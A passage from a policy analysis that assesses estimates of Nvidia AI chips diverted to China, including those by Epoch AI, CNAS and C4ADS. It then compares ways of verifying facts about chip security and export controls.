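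Epoch AI estimated how many chips were diverted to China in two ways. First, it added up cases from indictments and press investigations in which chips left legitimate channels, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. Second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by the chips each sells in a year. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so sellers advertise and some talk to reporters. The *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25.

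| Assumption | Epoch AI's range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of diversion detected so far | 10–80%, median 25% | Partly detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud |
| Accuracy of reported cases | 61–94%, median 80% | Judgement |
| Sellers in China in 2024 | 38–150 | An earlier CNAS estimate |
| Chips per seller per year | 204–12,000 | The same CNAS estimate |
| Share of smuggled chips that pass through such sellers | 57–96%, median 82% | Judgement, informed by known cases |

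The share detected matters most for diversion. Suppose known cases prove that 150,000 H100-equivalents were diverted. If these make up 80 per cent of all diversion, the total is about 188,000. At 25 per cent it is 600,000, and at 10 per cent it is 1.5 million. The comparison with tax evasion is a reasonable starting point, but tax authorities can audit a random sample of taxpayers to find out what they usually miss, and nobody has done this for chip buyers. Epoch AI is also inconsistent about the range for the share detected, as a note gives the upper end as 60 per cent instead of 80.

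The Supermicro indictment and the Megaspeed case account for about nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of diversion cases. Megaspeed is the Singapore cloud company that senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive about. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, so Epoch AI lists the remaining 50,000 as diverted or missing. They could be in storage or in a third country, and Epoch AI's model allows that none may have reached China. This part of the estimate also depends on Nvidia's own count.

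The diversion estimate has a median of about 530,000 and the resale estimate about 700,000. This agreement is encouraging, but the two estimates share some evidence. Five cases appear in both of Epoch AI's lists, and some of the chips that reporters saw on sale in China may have come from the Supermicro case. Averaging the two estimates also produces a narrower range than either has alone, which is justified only to the extent that their errors are independent.

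Estimates by CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk are close to Epoch AI's, but the three are better understood as successive versions of one estimate than as separate confirmations. CNAS estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk started from that figure and arrived at 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. CNAS's method also strongly influenced Epoch AI's resale model, and Epoch AI thanks writers of both earlier estimates for their feedback.

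C4ADS (2026), a Washington organisation that investigates illicit networks, counted only what it found in documents. In Chinese government records covering about six months, it found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. In trade data, it found 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. At the universities' average price of about $30,000 per chip, those shipments would have contained roughly 450 chips.

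C4ADS's count is therefore well under 1 per cent of Epoch AI's total. The two are compatible, since C4ADS says its figures almost certainly understate the problem. Its records are more useful for identifying buyers and routes, which an investigator can follow up. They can't show how much smuggling leaves no document naming the chip.

These traces are enough to reject Nvidia's November 2025 claim that there was no diversion. One proven case would be sufficient, and Epoch AI lists the Hao Global case, in which 1,776 H100s are believed to have reached China according to a plea deal. The wide range around 660,000 doesn't affect this conclusion.

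Nvidia later described the known diversion as insignificant compared with China's computing capacity, a claim that can be checked against Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch AI puts the known cases at nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself, which implies legal capacity of around 1.2 million. Smuggled chips would then make up 19 per cent of China's total at the bottom of Epoch AI's range, 35 per cent at the median and 57 per cent at the top. China may have had more capacity by October 2026, when Nvidia made its statement, but a fifth of the total at the end of 2025 was hardly insignificant. Nvidia's claim is easier to defend if it covers only the cases that courts have confirmed, because most of the 300,000 come from cases that are still allegations.

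The amount of smuggling also affects whether tracking is worthwhile. The location check in the earlier example wrongly flags 5 per cent of chips that were not smuggled. If smugglers had diverted 10 per cent of exported chips instead of 2, the share of flagged chips that were actually smuggled would rise from 29 to 69 per cent. An estimate of smuggling from court cases and resale markets can therefore change a finding about a mechanism, even though it contains no information about the mechanism.

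### Which route for which fact?

| Fact | Most suitable route | What could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an H100 accepts older firmware | Independent test | A refusal covers only the methods and versions that the team tried |
| Speed lost to confidential computing | Independent test | Results may not apply to the next generation |
| Free secure memory, or flaws in closed firmware | Access by agreement | The manufacturer may withhold the component that matters |
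| How a company guards its signing keys | Access by agreement, or an official inspection | Staff can prepare for a visit, and the public may see only a summary |
| Repair rates and network routes across cloud operators | Compulsory survey | Operators may count differently, and averages hide outliers |
| What managers knew about diversion, and when | Subpoena or sworn testimony | Documents may be missing and witnesses may not remember |
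| Number of chips smuggled | Traces | Nobody knows what share of cases has come to light |

A small research group can start an independent test, or an estimate from traces, without anyone's permission, but a test needs hardware. Two cases in Epoch AI's list imply a price of about $25,000 per H100, so eight chips like those in Gu and colleagues' server would cost around $200,000, not including the rest of the machine or the specialists' time. A group that needs only timings or speed measurements can rent a chip for a few days. A group testing physical attacks can't rent, because it must be free to destroy the chips.

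Estimates from traces need little equipment, but analysts have to collect cases for months and keep revising the total as new indictments appear. A review by agreement takes more skilled labour than either of the other methods, and the main obstacle is getting the company's consent. Google could offer Intel free security research and its business as a large customer in return. A think tank has little to offer Nvidia, but a cloud operator that buys tens of thousands of chips could make a published review a condition of its next order.

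A government could do the same through its own purchases, or make an outside review a condition of an export licence. It could also use a compulsory survey to find out what companies already know before anyone pays for tests. For example, it could require Nvidia to say whether it has ever tested the H100's rollback protection against an owner with laboratory equipment. If Nvidia said no, officials would know that it had no result to disclose and that someone would have to run the experiment.
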